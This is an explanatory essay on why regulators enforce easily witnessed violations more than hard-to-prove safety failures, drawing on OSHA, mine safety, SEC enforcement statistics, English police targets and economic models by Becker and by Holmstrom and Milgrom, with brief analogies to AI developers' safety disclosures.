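# Why easily witnessed violations get enforced and hard-to-prove safety failures do not

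## What makes one violation easy to witness and another hard to prove?

Safety law depends on someone checking whether organisations follow it. A passer-by, a customer or a reader of a public document can spot some breaches. Others stay hidden until an inspector runs a test, an employee talks or an accident happens. If authorities act mostly on the breaches that anyone can see, penalties may bear little relation to how dangerous the breaches are. This problem is old in factories, food plants and tax offices, and it now also concerns the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies publish some of their safety practices and keep others private.

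A chemical plant may be legally required to display a safety notice at its gate and to test the valve that shuts the process down in an emergency. If the notice is missing, a photograph is nearly enough to prove the violation. But the plant looks the same whether or not anyone has tested the valve. Evidence of a missed test would have to come from the maintenance log, a technician's memory, or how the valve performs in an emergency.

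American law imposes both kinds of duty. J. J. Keller's *Mechanical integrity* reprints an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that requires operators to inspect and test process equipment, including emergency shutdown systems. Under the *Field Operations Manual* of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, inspectors cite employers that break the agency's posting, recordkeeping or reporting rules. But they may cite a hazardous condition only if they can document that employees were exposed to it, normally within the previous six months, and the manual calls for photographs, measurements and interviews.

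### Noticing, attributing and proving

Calling a violation "visible" treats three steps as one: noticing that something is wrong, attributing it to a responsible party, and proving it to the legal standard.

The distinction between the first two steps comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an injury turns into a dispute through "naming, blaming and claiming", in which a person recognises an experience as an injury, holds someone responsible and asks that party for a remedy. In one example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. Their closeness to the hazard had not helped them name it. Felstiner and colleagues held that most potential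 disputes drop out at these early stages, so complaint files and court dockets are a heavily filtered sample of injuries.

The harm from a violation can be easy to notice even when it is hard to tell who caused it. People with food poisoning know that something is wrong but seldom know which processing plant to blame. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that because contamination is hard to trace to one plant, each plant has too little reason to prevent it.

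An enforcer has to support a claim with evidence. According to Halprin's *Review Commission Overcomes Outdated Elements-of-Violation Mantra to Find No Employer Knowledge*, the government must prove four things by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) to establish a breach of an OSHA standard. It must show that the standard applied, the employer failed to comply, employees were exposed, and the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. Where no specific standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use the "general duty clause", the statutory duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

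That clause is hard to use. According to a summary by the training company Atlantic Training, Kim Stille, then acting head of OSHA's enforcement programmes, told area offices in a November 2018 memo that they could not base a general duty citation only on a measured exposure above an occupational limit or a documented exposure to a recognised carcinogen. They also had to prove that the hazard was recognised, that it was causing or likely to cause death or physical harm, and that a feasible and useful remedy existed. If they could not prove every element, they were to send a hazard alert letter instead. In such a case the inspector has measured the hazard and knows whose factory it is in, and only the lack of proof prevents a citation.

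### Four observers

How far a case gets depends a good deal on who can observe the violation. Four observers can be ranked by how widely their view is shared, from most to least.

| Observer | What this person can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | What is in plain view, with no special knowledge | A missing notice at the gate |
| An affected third party | What happens to them as a neighbour, customer or user | A solvent smell in the next street, a wrong charge on a bill |
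| An expert reading public documents | Whether published facts meet a published rule | A reported emission above the permitted limit |
| A person with inside access | Equipment, records, internal tests and conduct | A valve that nobody has tested |

An *easily witnessed violation* is a breach that people outside the organisation can see and document without special access, which covers the upper three rungs. A *hard-to-prove safety failure* is a lack of safety that only inside access, expert testing or evidence from an accident can show. Neither term describes how serious the problem is. OSHA's manual gives the example of a crew working at the unguarded edge of a floor 30 feet above the ground. A pedestrian could photograph that on an open building site, and a fall from that height can kill. Many gaps in internal paperwork, which outsiders can't see, endanger nobody.

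Inside access also doesn't guarantee proof. Federal inspectors have long worked inside operating American meat plants, examining carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". The method is ineffective against microscopic contamination, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, so even an inspector inside the plant needs a laboratory to prove it.

A violation may be hard to prove because the firm deliberately made it so. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, drew attention to firms that reduce the "inspectability" of their own activities, which makes violations harder and more expensive to verify. The evidence Heyes cited was extensive but anecdotal.

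### How the form of a rule changes who can check it

Lawmakers also have some control over how easy a violation is to prove, because they can write quite different rules for the same danger. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

Rules on means specify what a firm must install or do. An observer with access can check compliance by comparing what is there with the rule, and a guardrail is often easier to get to than an interlock inside a reactor. Compliance is also easier to check when it leaves a lasting trace. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit may be enough to confirm that a firm has installed refrigeration equipment, whereas checking for clean work surfaces may require an almost continuous presence, because a firm may clean them only while the inspector is there. Testing a valve is more like cleaning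 than like installing a refrigerator, because an inspector who arrives after the test can check only the record of it.

Rules on results set a level of performance and leave the method to the firm. They work only if the government can measure the result. Some results can be measured with an instrument in a day. In another of OSHA's examples, an eight-hour air sample shows methylene chloride, a solvent, at 100 parts per million, against a limit of 25. For rare accidents, there may be nothing to measure. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-20 chance of exploding in any year and another has a 1-in-200 chance. The more dangerous plant has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and the safer one about 95 per cent. A rule against explosions would treat the two alike for most of that time.

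Rules requiring a management process developed partly in response to this problem. The firm must analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow the plan. Under the main version in food safety, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, the processor identifies the points at which it can control contamination, sets a limit for each, monitors them and keeps records. Coglianese and Lazer think such rules make most sense where results are hard to measure and firms are too varied for one prescribed technology. Hidden failures are common under those conditions, so the rules best suited to hidden risks are also awkward to enforce. Coglianese and Lazer also consider the meaning of "good management" somewhat open-ended.

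Anyone allowed to see a plan can easily check that it exists. Judging its quality takes expertise, and checking whether staff follow it day to day takes even more access. Early American experience with food safety plans was discouraging on both counts. The Food and Drug Administration inspected a single product line at fish processors once a year, and in about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether the plant carried out its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, especially if it is expensive to fix.

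They accept that checking plans can be useful. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans, and in one survey about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning can be enough when a firm discovers that safety saves it money. But they argue that when safety costs money on balance, a regulator that can evaluate only the planning should not expect firms to follow through.

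Disclosure rules make some facts easier for outsiders to check. In *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, Carrigan and Harrington (2015) describe them as rules that make firms gather and provide information without obliging them to act on it. An outside expert can then see whether a firm published what it had to. But often only insiders can tell whether the published figures are true, and the same holds for an AI developer's published account of its own tests.

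Liability standards also determine how much an enforcer has to prove. Under strict liability, the enforcer only has to show that the defendant committed the breach or caused the harm. Under negligence, it must also show that the defendant took less care than it reasonably should have, which usually requires evidence about available precautions and what managers knew. Much of that evidence is in internal emails and meeting notes, so a negligence standard makes a case harder to prove. OSHA's ordinary burden lies somewhere in between, since it includes showing what the employer knew or could have known.

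Strict liability helps less than it may seem to, because someone still has to prove who caused the harm, as in the food poisoning case. If liability attaches only to harm, an untested valve creates none until it fails. The law could instead attach liability to the missing test, but someone would still have to obtain the log to show that the test was missed.

### Tilt, crowding out and three explanations

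An *enforcement tilt* exists when easily witnessed violations receive a larger share of enforcement than their share of the harm justifies. If unguarded edges drew 40 per cent of citations and caused 40 per cent of deaths, there would be no tilt, however visible the edges were. Claiming a tilt therefore requires some estimate of harm, and harm from hidden failures is hard to estimate for the same reasons the failures are hard to prove.

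Enforcing easily witnessed violations more often than hard-to-prove ones does not necessarily do harm. An inspector may cite a missing notice in an hour that nobody would otherwise have spent checking valves. The more worrying claims are that attention to visible violations reduces work on safety. *Enforcer-side crowding out* means that work on easily witnessed violations takes an authority's time and money away from hard-to-prove failures. *Firm-side crowding out* means that a regulated organisation moves effort from unseen safety to whatever outsiders can see. Either could happen without the other. Evidence of the first would come from an authority's staff hours and case files, and evidence of the second from a firm's budgets and accident records.

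If enforcement does favor easily witnessed violations, there are three rival explanations for why hidden failures rarely appear in the record, apart from any incentive enforcers may have to prefer cases that take fewer resources. Authorities may not detect the failures, they may detect them but not pursue them, or no law may forbid them.

Without a specific limit on a fume, dust or other health hazard, OSHA has to prove the hazard from scratch. *Unequal Risk* (Center for Public Integrity, 2015) reports that the agency had issued only 36 health standards and relied on mostly outdated exposure limits for the 470 substances it regulated, while many more went unregulated. It also rarely used the general duty clause for health violations because it had concluded that the burden of proof was too steep. An outdated limit can even protect an employer. According to the Congressional Research Service's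 *The OSH Act*, an employer who complies with a standard can use that as a defence to a general duty charge, unless the standard is inadequate and the employer knew it.

The remedy depends on the explanation. More inspectors would help with undetected failures but do little about cases the agency already knows of and cannot prove. If no rule covers the conduct, a new rule is needed.

### The violations that never enter the record

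Counting enforcement cases cannot settle which of these explanations is right, because an enforcement record includes only the violations that somebody detected. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay published by the *Texas Law Review*, points out that a year without enforcement actions is equally consistent with full compliance and with rampant violation. The essay criticises regulators, journalists and scholars for looking "where the light is", at numbers of rules, audits and penalties.

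The recorded violation rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of violations that inspectors detect. Suppose inspectors record missing notices at 30 per cent of plants and untested valves at 3 per cent. If they catch every missing notice but only one untested valve in twenty, the true rates are 30 and 60 per cent, so untested valves are twice as common as missing notices.

One response is to use reports from other observers. *Building Better Compliance* praises a study of corporate crime by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin for using consumer complaints, whistleblower reports and the suspicious activity reports filed with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. These sources improve on penalty counts, but each misses some violations; customers, for example, do not complain about what they cannot see.

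Another response is the statistical method that Feinstein (1990) set out in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, in which each entry in an enforcement record depends on whether the firm broke the rule and whether an inspector found the breach. Konisky and Reenock (2013) explain it clearly in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*. A "compliant" entry may mean that the firm obeyed or that the inspector missed something, so the method estimates two equations together, one for violation and one for detection. To tell them apart, the researcher needs something that affects only one of them. For instance, if one inspector keeps finding twice as many breaches as another at similar plants, the difference probably lies in the inspectors.

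To estimate violations separately from their detection, Konisky and Reenock used the level at which officials in each state agency sign off enforcement actions, reasonably assuming that firms neither know nor care about this. Their data covered about 40,000 facilities a year under the US Clean Air Act from 2001 to 2004. Facilities in poorer and in more Hispanic communities were more likely to commit serious violations, and regulators were less likely to record them. They found no such pattern for African American communities. A conventional one-equation model gave smaller estimates of the Hispanic and class effects on violation, as one would expect if missed violations were counted as compliance.

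The method has also produced estimates of how much examiners miss. Feinstein's *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991) estimated that the average US tax examiner found about half of the evasion present, with large differences between examiners. His *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) is closer to the valve example. It applied the same idea to more than a thousand nuclear inspections and examined how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences at the reactors.

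Feinstein warned readers to treat the absolute detection rates in the tax study with caution, because separating evasion from detection depends on statistical assumptions. Deeply hidden failures call for even more caution, because the method relies on some inspectors finding more than their colleagues do. If no inspector ever tests the valve, there is no such difference to use, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The method also addresses only the first of the rival explanations. Citation records omit a hazard that OSHA measured and answered with a letter, and violation data omit conduct that no rule forbids.

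## Why would an enforcer prefer cases that are cheap to prove?

A firm deciding whether to skip a safety test has reason to consider how often inspectors catch such failures. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gives the standard economic account of this decision. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. The expected punishment is p × f, where p is the probability of conviction and f is the punishment expressed in money. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

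Heyes notes that an inspection may miss a breach or yield too little evidence for a penalty. The probability of a penalty, p, is therefore the chance of an inspection, times the chance that the inspector spots the breach, times the chance that the agency can then prove it. Suppose inspectors visit 30 per cent of plants a year. On those visits, they spot 95 per cent of missing notices and can prove 95 per cent of those, so p is about 27 per cent. They spot 5 per cent of untested valves and can prove 40 per cent of those, so p is 0.6 per cent. A $10,000 fine then has an expected cost of about $2,700 for a missing notice and $60 for an untested valve.

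A much larger fine for the valve violation would deter only firms with enough to lose. If skipping the test saves $30,000, the fine has to exceed $5 million. A firm with only $2 million to lose faces an expected loss of at most $12,000, so no fine will deter it. And if nobody ever detects the failure, the expected punishment is zero however large the fine.

Becker's model nevertheless contains a strong argument for rare, heavy penalties. Raising the probability of conviction, p, takes more police, judges and lawyers, whereas raising the fine, f, costs society little because it mostly moves money from one party to another. If offenders respond only to p × f, the cheapest policy is a tiny p and an enormous f. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and that offenders who like taking risks respond more to p than to f. He cited estimates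 for seven American felonies in which p usually had the larger effect, but those were crimes like robbery and burglary, which differ greatly from a maintenance manager's budget decisions.

### What happened when mine inspectors turned up more often

American mines come closer, because their regulator raised penalties and inspections within a few months of each other. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) examines both changes using records from 2004 to 2009. The Mine Safety and Health Administration raised its penalties sharply in April 2007. In an example published with the new rule, the average fine at one coal mine went from $68 to $586. That October the agency announced its "100 Percent Plan", promising to carry out every regular inspection the law required, which it had not been doing. The law required four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines.

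Some local offices then increased inspections much more than others, and Gmeiner and Gmeiner compared accidents at mines under the different offices. They found no improvement in safety after the penalty increase but before inspections rose. After the plan began, accidents started to fall at mines whose local offices had increased inspections by more than the median, while the trend at other mines did not change. By the end of 2009, the estimated reduction was about 40 per cent at the affected surface mines, where inspections had risen by about 40 per cent, and about 20 per cent at the affected underground mines, where inspections had risen by only about 10 per cent.

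Those figures measure how far accidents had departed from their earlier trend after two years. The simple averages changed much less. At the affected surface mines, accidents per quarter fell from 0.348 between the two policy changes to 0.318 afterwards. Underground, the proportional drop was larger at the mines without extra inspections, where accidents had already been declining. The higher fines had only about six months to work before the plan started, so a delayed response to fines could look like a response to inspections, although one would expect to see that delayed response at both groups of mines.

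The study also does not show that fines are useless. It tested more inspections only under the new, higher penalties, and Gmeiner and Gmeiner warn against drawing general conclusions about either tool. They suggest that mines may treat a fine as the price of a violation, or that the fines were still too small. Li (2020), which they cite, found that coal mines became safer after the same penalty increase, but looked at "flagrant" violations, where a fine can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. These results fit Becker's arithmetic reasonably well, because the fine, f, is still small after an eightfold increase on $68.

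Broader comparisons of mine fines are harder to interpret. MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019) describes a Labor Department audit that found no correlation between penalties paid and mine safety over 18 years. An earlier NPR investigation found injury rates 50 per cent higher at mines that persistently ignored their penalties than at mines that paid. Neither comparison isolates the effect of fines, since dangerous mines also receive more of them.

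It would also be rash to assume that more inspections of the usual kind reduce hidden dangers, such as the risk of an explosion, as well as they prevent ordinary injuries, such as falls from ladders. Most accidents in the Gmeiners' data were of the ordinary kind, and fewer than one in 200 killed anyone. In a separate study of mine disasters and fatalities, Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that inspections and penalties increased at a mine after a death there. Less severe accidents then fell by 14 per cent, but severe ones did not change significantly. Severe accidents are so rare, though, that the statistics could miss a real improvement.

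### An agency with 1,000 hours

Becker's model explains why a firm might neglect a failure that nobody can prove. The enforcer also has to decide how to use limited staff time. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff hours and can spend them on either of two kinds of case.

| | Visible case | Hidden case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per case | 10 | 400 |
| Chance of winning | 95% | 40% |
| Harm prevented by a win | 1 unit | 200 units |
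| Cases in 1,000 hours | 100 | 2.5 |
| Expected wins | 95 | 1 |
| Expected harm prevented | 95 units | 200 units |

An agency that counts wins will take the visible cases, which lead the hidden ones by 95 to 1 on that measure. With the same staff, law and evidence, it would take the hidden cases if it counted harm instead, because they lead by 200 to 95.

The harm prevented per hour is the chance of winning times the harm a win prevents, divided by the hours the case takes. It is 0.095 units for a visible case and 0.2 for a hidden one. Any one of these changes alone would make the two equal: a hidden win prevents 95 units of harm instead of 200, the chance of winning the hidden case drops to 19 per cent, or the hidden case takes about 842 hours.

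Most agencies presumably care about both wins and harm, but even a small attachment to wins can reverse the choice. Suppose an agency's leaders value each win as much as preventing w units of harm, on top of the harm the win itself prevents. Visible cases then score 95w + 95 and hidden cases score w + 200, so the visible cases come out ahead once w exceeds about 1.1. Leaders who value a win in itself only slightly more than the harm prevented by a trivial case will therefore give up an investigation that prevents 200 times as much harm.

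The example leaves out diminishing returns and deterrence, which both matter in a real office. The hundredth visible case probably prevents less harm than the first, so a sensible agency would bring both kinds of case, dividing its time so that the last hour spent on each prevents the same amount of harm. The estimate of harm prevented should also include deterrence, since one conviction may persuade other firms to test their valves. If the agency brings no hidden cases, p for hidden failures falls to zero across the industry.

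### Rewarding one task when nobody can measure the other

Leaders who count wins also change how their staff divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward a task it can measure when the same worker also has a task it cannot measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

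Take an inspector who closes visible cases (task 1) and investigates hidden failures (task 2). The model uses these symbols:

- t₁ and t₂ are the inspector's effort on each task.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the benefit to the agency. B₁ and B₂ are the extra benefit from a little more effort on task 1 or task 2.
- C(t₁, t₂) is the personal cost of the effort to the inspector. C₁ and C₂ are the extra cost of a little more effort on each task.
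- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast those extra costs rise as effort on the same task rises. C₁₂ is how much more effort on one task raises the extra cost of effort on the other.
- s₁² is the variance of the noise in measuring task 1, and r is the inspector's aversion to risk.
- a₁ is the reward rate, the amount the inspector receives per unit of measured performance on task 1.

The agency observes t₁ plus random noise and pays a fixed salary plus a₁ times what it observes. The inspector's net benefit is the salary, plus a₁t₁, minus C, minus ½ra₁²s₁². The last term is the cost of the risk the inspector bears because the reward depends partly on luck.

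The inspector adds effort to each task until more is not worth it, which for task 1 is where C₁ = a₁. Task 2 earns no reward, so the inspector stops where C₂ = 0. The inspector may still put some effort into task 2, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do some work without extra pay.

Suppose the agency wants slightly more effort on task 1. Each extra unit of t₁ raises C₂ by C₁₂, so the inspector changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero. With this adjustment, the agency must raise a₁ by K = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to get one more unit of t₁. K is positive under the model's assumptions about costs.

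The salary only divides the total between the two sides, so the best a₁ is the one that maximises B − C − ½ra₁²s₁². One more unit of t₁ brings a gain of B₁ and costs the inspector C₁, which equals a₁. It also changes the benefit from task 2 by −B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, with no matching change in cost because C₂ is zero. And since it requires raising a₁ by K, it adds ra₁s₁²K to the cost of risk. At the best reward rate the gains and costs balance:

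B₁ − a₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = ra₁s₁²K

Solving for a₁ and writing K out in full gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result:

**a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rs₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

The result depends mostly on the sign of C₁₂. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and every extra visible case takes effort away from hidden ones. The numerator subtracts the value of that lost effort. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the numerator grows, because rewarding work on visible cases also increases work on hidden ones. An example with invented numbers, in which B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rs₁² all equal 1, shows the size of the effect.

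| How the tasks interact | Best a₁ if hidden work is equally valuable (B₂ = 1) | Best a₁ if hidden work is three times as valuable (B₂ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Support each other (C₁₂ = −0.5) | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) | 0.29 | −0.29 |

In the last cell, the agency would do best to penalise visible cases. In practice it would probably pay nothing for them, because a penalty would let inspectors earn more by holding cases back. C₁₂ also appears squared in the denominator, so a stronger link of either sign makes effort on task 1 more responsive to reward and raises a₁. This second effect can outweigh the first when the hidden task has little value and the measurement is very noisy.

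Measuring the visible task better does not solve the problem. Even with no noise, when s₁² is zero, a₁ is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, which can still be zero or negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who can move effort freely between two tasks, so that only total effort matters. A worker paid for task 1 but not task 2 will then drop task 2, so an employer who needs both should pay a flat wage.

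That advice depends on the worker doing some of the unmeasured task willingly. If inspectors would never open a hidden case without a reward, paying less for visible cases would only reduce the number of visible cases. Whether the advice applies to an agency therefore depends partly on its staff, and many people who become safety inspectors presumably want to prevent accidents.

The same model describes a firm facing a regulator, with the regulator in the employer's place and the firm choosing the effort. Here a₁ is the penalty the firm avoids, or the approval it gains, per unit of visible compliance. Because an explosion would be expensive, the firm will put some effort, t₂, into testing valves even without a reward. If the same three engineers write the public safety reports and test the valves, C₁₂ is positive and tougher enforcement of reporting could reduce testing. The same enforcement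 could increase testing if writing the report forces the firm to find out which valves nobody has tested, which would make C₁₂ negative. The theory allows both, so only evidence on how firms respond can show which effect occurs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work to avoid this problem. In their model of two workers, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and offer strong rewards only to the first. For an agency, this would mean creating a separate unit for complex investigations and not judging its staff on case numbers. That would protect the unit's hours once the agency has set them, but someone would still have to decide how large the unit should be.

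### Agencies that counted cases

OSHA used the number of inspections as its main measure of enforcement until 2015. Haynes Boone's *New Enforcement Weighting System to Allow Inspections* (2016), a law firm's note to employers, says that this in effect penalised inspectors and area offices for taking on complex inspections, because a simple one counted just as much. David Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, similarly said that "All inspections aren't equal" in a speech quoted in National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting*.

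From October 2015, OSHA gave extra "enforcement units" to more complex inspections. It compared the hours of work and the days to completion for each type of inspection with the overall averages of 27.8 hours and 36 days, then averaged the two ratios. A type that took twice the average hours and twice the average days earned two units per inspection. This removed the penalty for slow work, but OSHA (2019) acknowledged in a white paper on revising the system that the formula covered the resources an inspection needed and left out its value or impact.

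The revised system multiplied the old weights by a factor for priority. Inspections of chemical process safety had a base weight of 2.5 and earned 5 units, while scheduled inspections under programmes aimed at falls, electrocution and other leading causes of death had a base weight of 0.5 and earned 3. For the resources of an average inspection, process safety therefore earned two units and the scheduled inspections earned six, so an office that wanted the most units for its time would have chosen the scheduled inspections.

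That may well have been the right choice. Falls are easy to see, but they also kill many construction workers, and OSHA chose the weights for that reason. The system also gave credit for completed inspections but not for citations, so inspectors didn't need to look for easy violations to score well. The weights recorded the agency's advance judgement of how much harm an inspection would prevent, not the harm it actually prevented. OSHA has since changed the measure again, replacing the weights in the 2025 fiscal year with an "Enforcement Impact Index" that gives credit for resource-heavy cases, targeted hazards and agency priorities, according to its *2024 enforcement summary*.

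The British government's *2004 Spending Review PSAs* (2004) gave the criminal justice system, including English police forces, a crude target of bringing offenders to justice for 1.25 million crimes in 2007-08. The count rose from 1.025 million in 2002 to 1.434 million in the year to June 2007, an increase of about 40 per cent. Bateman (2008), in *'Target practice'*, argued that the police had achieved this largely by dealing formally with minor misbehaviour that would once have earned an informal warning.

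Between 2002/03 and 2006/07, the share of violent offences that police counted as solved fell from 54 to 51 per cent, while the share that ended in a charge, caution or other formal sanction rose from 36 to 46 per cent. So the police were turning more of the solved crimes into countable results without solving a larger share of violent crimes. Recorded offending by children also rose after 2003, fastest among younger children and girls, while children's own reports of their offending stayed level.

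Bateman worked for Nacro, a charity that had criticised the target, and much of the argument relies on timing. Still, a sudden change in children's behaviour does not easily explain the pattern. Police officers complained of the same pressure. Christian Today's *Targets mean police focus on minor crime* describes a report by the writer Harriet Sergeant in which a child's theft of a chocolate bar counted as much as a solved murder, and senior officers could earn bonuses of £5,000 to £15,000 for meeting targets.

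The English figures are good evidence that a target based on counting cases draws enforcers to those that are easy to prove, but weaker evidence that this takes effort away from harder cases. A government-commissioned review led by Ronnie Flanagan criticised the target for diverting police from the offences that worried the public most. But the share of violent crime solved fell only slightly, from 54 to 51 per cent, and the fall could have had other causes.

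### Losing in court and waiting for the credit

An agency without a numerical target may still avoid hidden cases because it might lose them. In the invented budget, the agency can complete two hidden cases a year, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. An agency head who pursues only those two has a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of losing both and ending the year with nothing to report. One who brings 100 visible cases will almost certainly win about 95. The hidden cases prevent more harm when averaged over decades, but few officials stay that long, and a legislature setting next year's budget sees one year's results.

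A reviewing body can also reduce a penalty or reverse an order after the agency has announced it. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014), a law review article written after the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, argues that tougher enforcement would achieve little if the commission that reviews contested cases kept reversing orders and reducing penalties. Firms have more reason to contest large penalties, so the most serious cases often face the greatest risk of reduction or reversal. Losing on a point of law may also make similar cases harder for the agency to win.

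Quick results also bring political credit. A case that takes three years may end under a different agency head, who will announce the victory. Agencies that publish annual case totals, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, have a reason to favor work that finishes within the year. Success against a hidden failure is usually invisible, because the result is that something, such as an explosion, does not happen. Becker noticed a related pressure on budgets. Cutting the probability of conviction saves money immediately, and harsher sentences seem to make up for it, so politicians are always tempted to spend little on detection and severely punish the few who are caught.

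A disaster can temporarily reverse these incentives. As one sign of this, Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that inspections and penalties increased after mine deaths. By then, though, the accident has supplied evidence that makes a failure that was hard to prove before much easier to establish.

### In defence of cheap cases

An agency may have good reasons to prefer cases that are cheap to prove. It can reach 100 firms in the time it would take to investigate two or three, which makes punishment far more certain. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty matters more than severity, and quoted a judge, Lord Shawness, who held this view. The mine study offers limited support, since the visits that seem to have reduced accidents were routine.

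A blunt rule can be justified if violations are cheap to detect. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why governments so often use blunt limits, such as fishing rules and zoning restrictions, where economists would usually recommend a tax. They answered that breaches of a blunt limit can be cheaper to discover than unpaid taxes, and that this saving can make the limit the better policy. By the same reasoning, an agency might do more good by enforcing a rough rule everywhere than a precise one almost nowhere.

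Fairness is another reason to prefer cases that are easy to prove. When penalties are rare and heavy, one firm can be ruined while another that behaved identically goes unpunished. A rule that anyone can check leaves officials less room to choose whom to pursue and lets firms see whether they comply. Investigating hidden violations also burdens firms that did nothing wrong. At a 40 per cent success rate, the agency puts three of every five firms it investigates through a 400-hour investigation without proving a violation, and some of them will have tested every valve. Enforcing easily proved violations can also be unfair, as it was when English children acquired police records for trivial offences.

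The figure of 200 units is weak, because an agency knows roughly how many hours a visible case takes and how often it wins one, but usually has little evidence for its estimate of the harm from a hidden failure. If the true figure is 90, the visible cases were the better use of the 1,000 hours. This doubt matters less as the possible harm grows. If a hidden win prevented 1,000 units, the investigation would be worth its 400 hours even with a 4 per cent chance of success, but an agency that counted wins would still never open it.

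## Do enforcement records show the tilt?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, resembles the invented agency with 1,000 hours. It publishes its number of enforcement actions every October and cites the figure when it asks Congress for money. If counting cases leads an enforcer to favour breaches that take little work to prove, that preference should be visible in the SEC's record.

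### Late filings and Bernard Madoff

In October 2013 the SEC's new chair, Mary Jo White, announced that the agency would pursue small violations as well as large ones, a policy modelled on the "broken windows" policing of 1990s New York. White (2013), in *Remarks at the Securities Enforcement Forum*, argued that minor violations, if ignored, "can feed bigger ones" and lead people to treat the law as "toothless guidelines".

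In September 2014 the agency brought 36 cases over company insiders' failure to report trades in their own firms' shares on time. It had already stepped up enforcement of Rule 105, which restricts short selling (betting that a price will fall) just before a public share offering. It brought two Rule 105 cases in fiscal 2012, 23 in fiscal 2013, which ended just before the speech, and 30 in fiscal 2014. Late insider reports and breaches of Rule 105 are both strict-liability offences.

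In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) examined fifteen years of SEC cases and found that the move towards such offences had started well before White's speech. The largest group was companies that had stopped filing their quarterly and annual reports. Anyone can see that a report is missing from the public register, so few securities violations are easier to witness. The SEC used to bring about ten of these cases a year, but it brought more than fifty a year from 2005 and more than a hundred a year from 2010. Their share of all enforcement actions rose from 2 per cent in fiscal 2003 to 20 per cent in fiscal 2013, when they accounted for 35 per cent of defendants.

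These cases are very easy to win because most of the companies are empty shells that never answer, so the agency wins by default. In the agency's other cases in fiscal 2009, only about 9 per cent of defendants failed to respond. The only sanction in these easily won cases is to cancel the registration of the company's shares.

Late-filing cases also raised the SEC's annual total. The agency reported a record 755 enforcement actions for fiscal 2014, 50 per cent more than in 2000. Many of them were second or third proceedings against the same person for the same conduct. Robert Gist, whom the agency accused of defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million, appears three times in the 2013 total, once for the fraud and twice for separate proceedings to bar him from the securities industry and from practising before the SEC. Once Velikonja removed repeat proceedings, contempt cases and late filings,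 the number of actions was more or less flat from 2002 to 2014. The total had grown by about a hundred since 2004, but late-filing cases had grown by more than that, so the number of cases in which the agency had to prove intent or negligence had fallen.

Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency disagreed with several of the study's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). The agency still began reporting follow-on cases separately about a month after Velikonja circulated a draft.

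So the mix of cases did tilt, at least by number. It is much less clear whether this took effort away from fraud, because late-filing cases take little staff time. Suppose each one takes 40 hours, which is probably more than a default judgment needs. The 132 cases of fiscal 2013, a fifth of the agency's total, would then have taken about 5,300 hours. That is a year's work for roughly three people in a division that employed more than a thousand, so these cases may have used well under 1 per cent of the agency's time.

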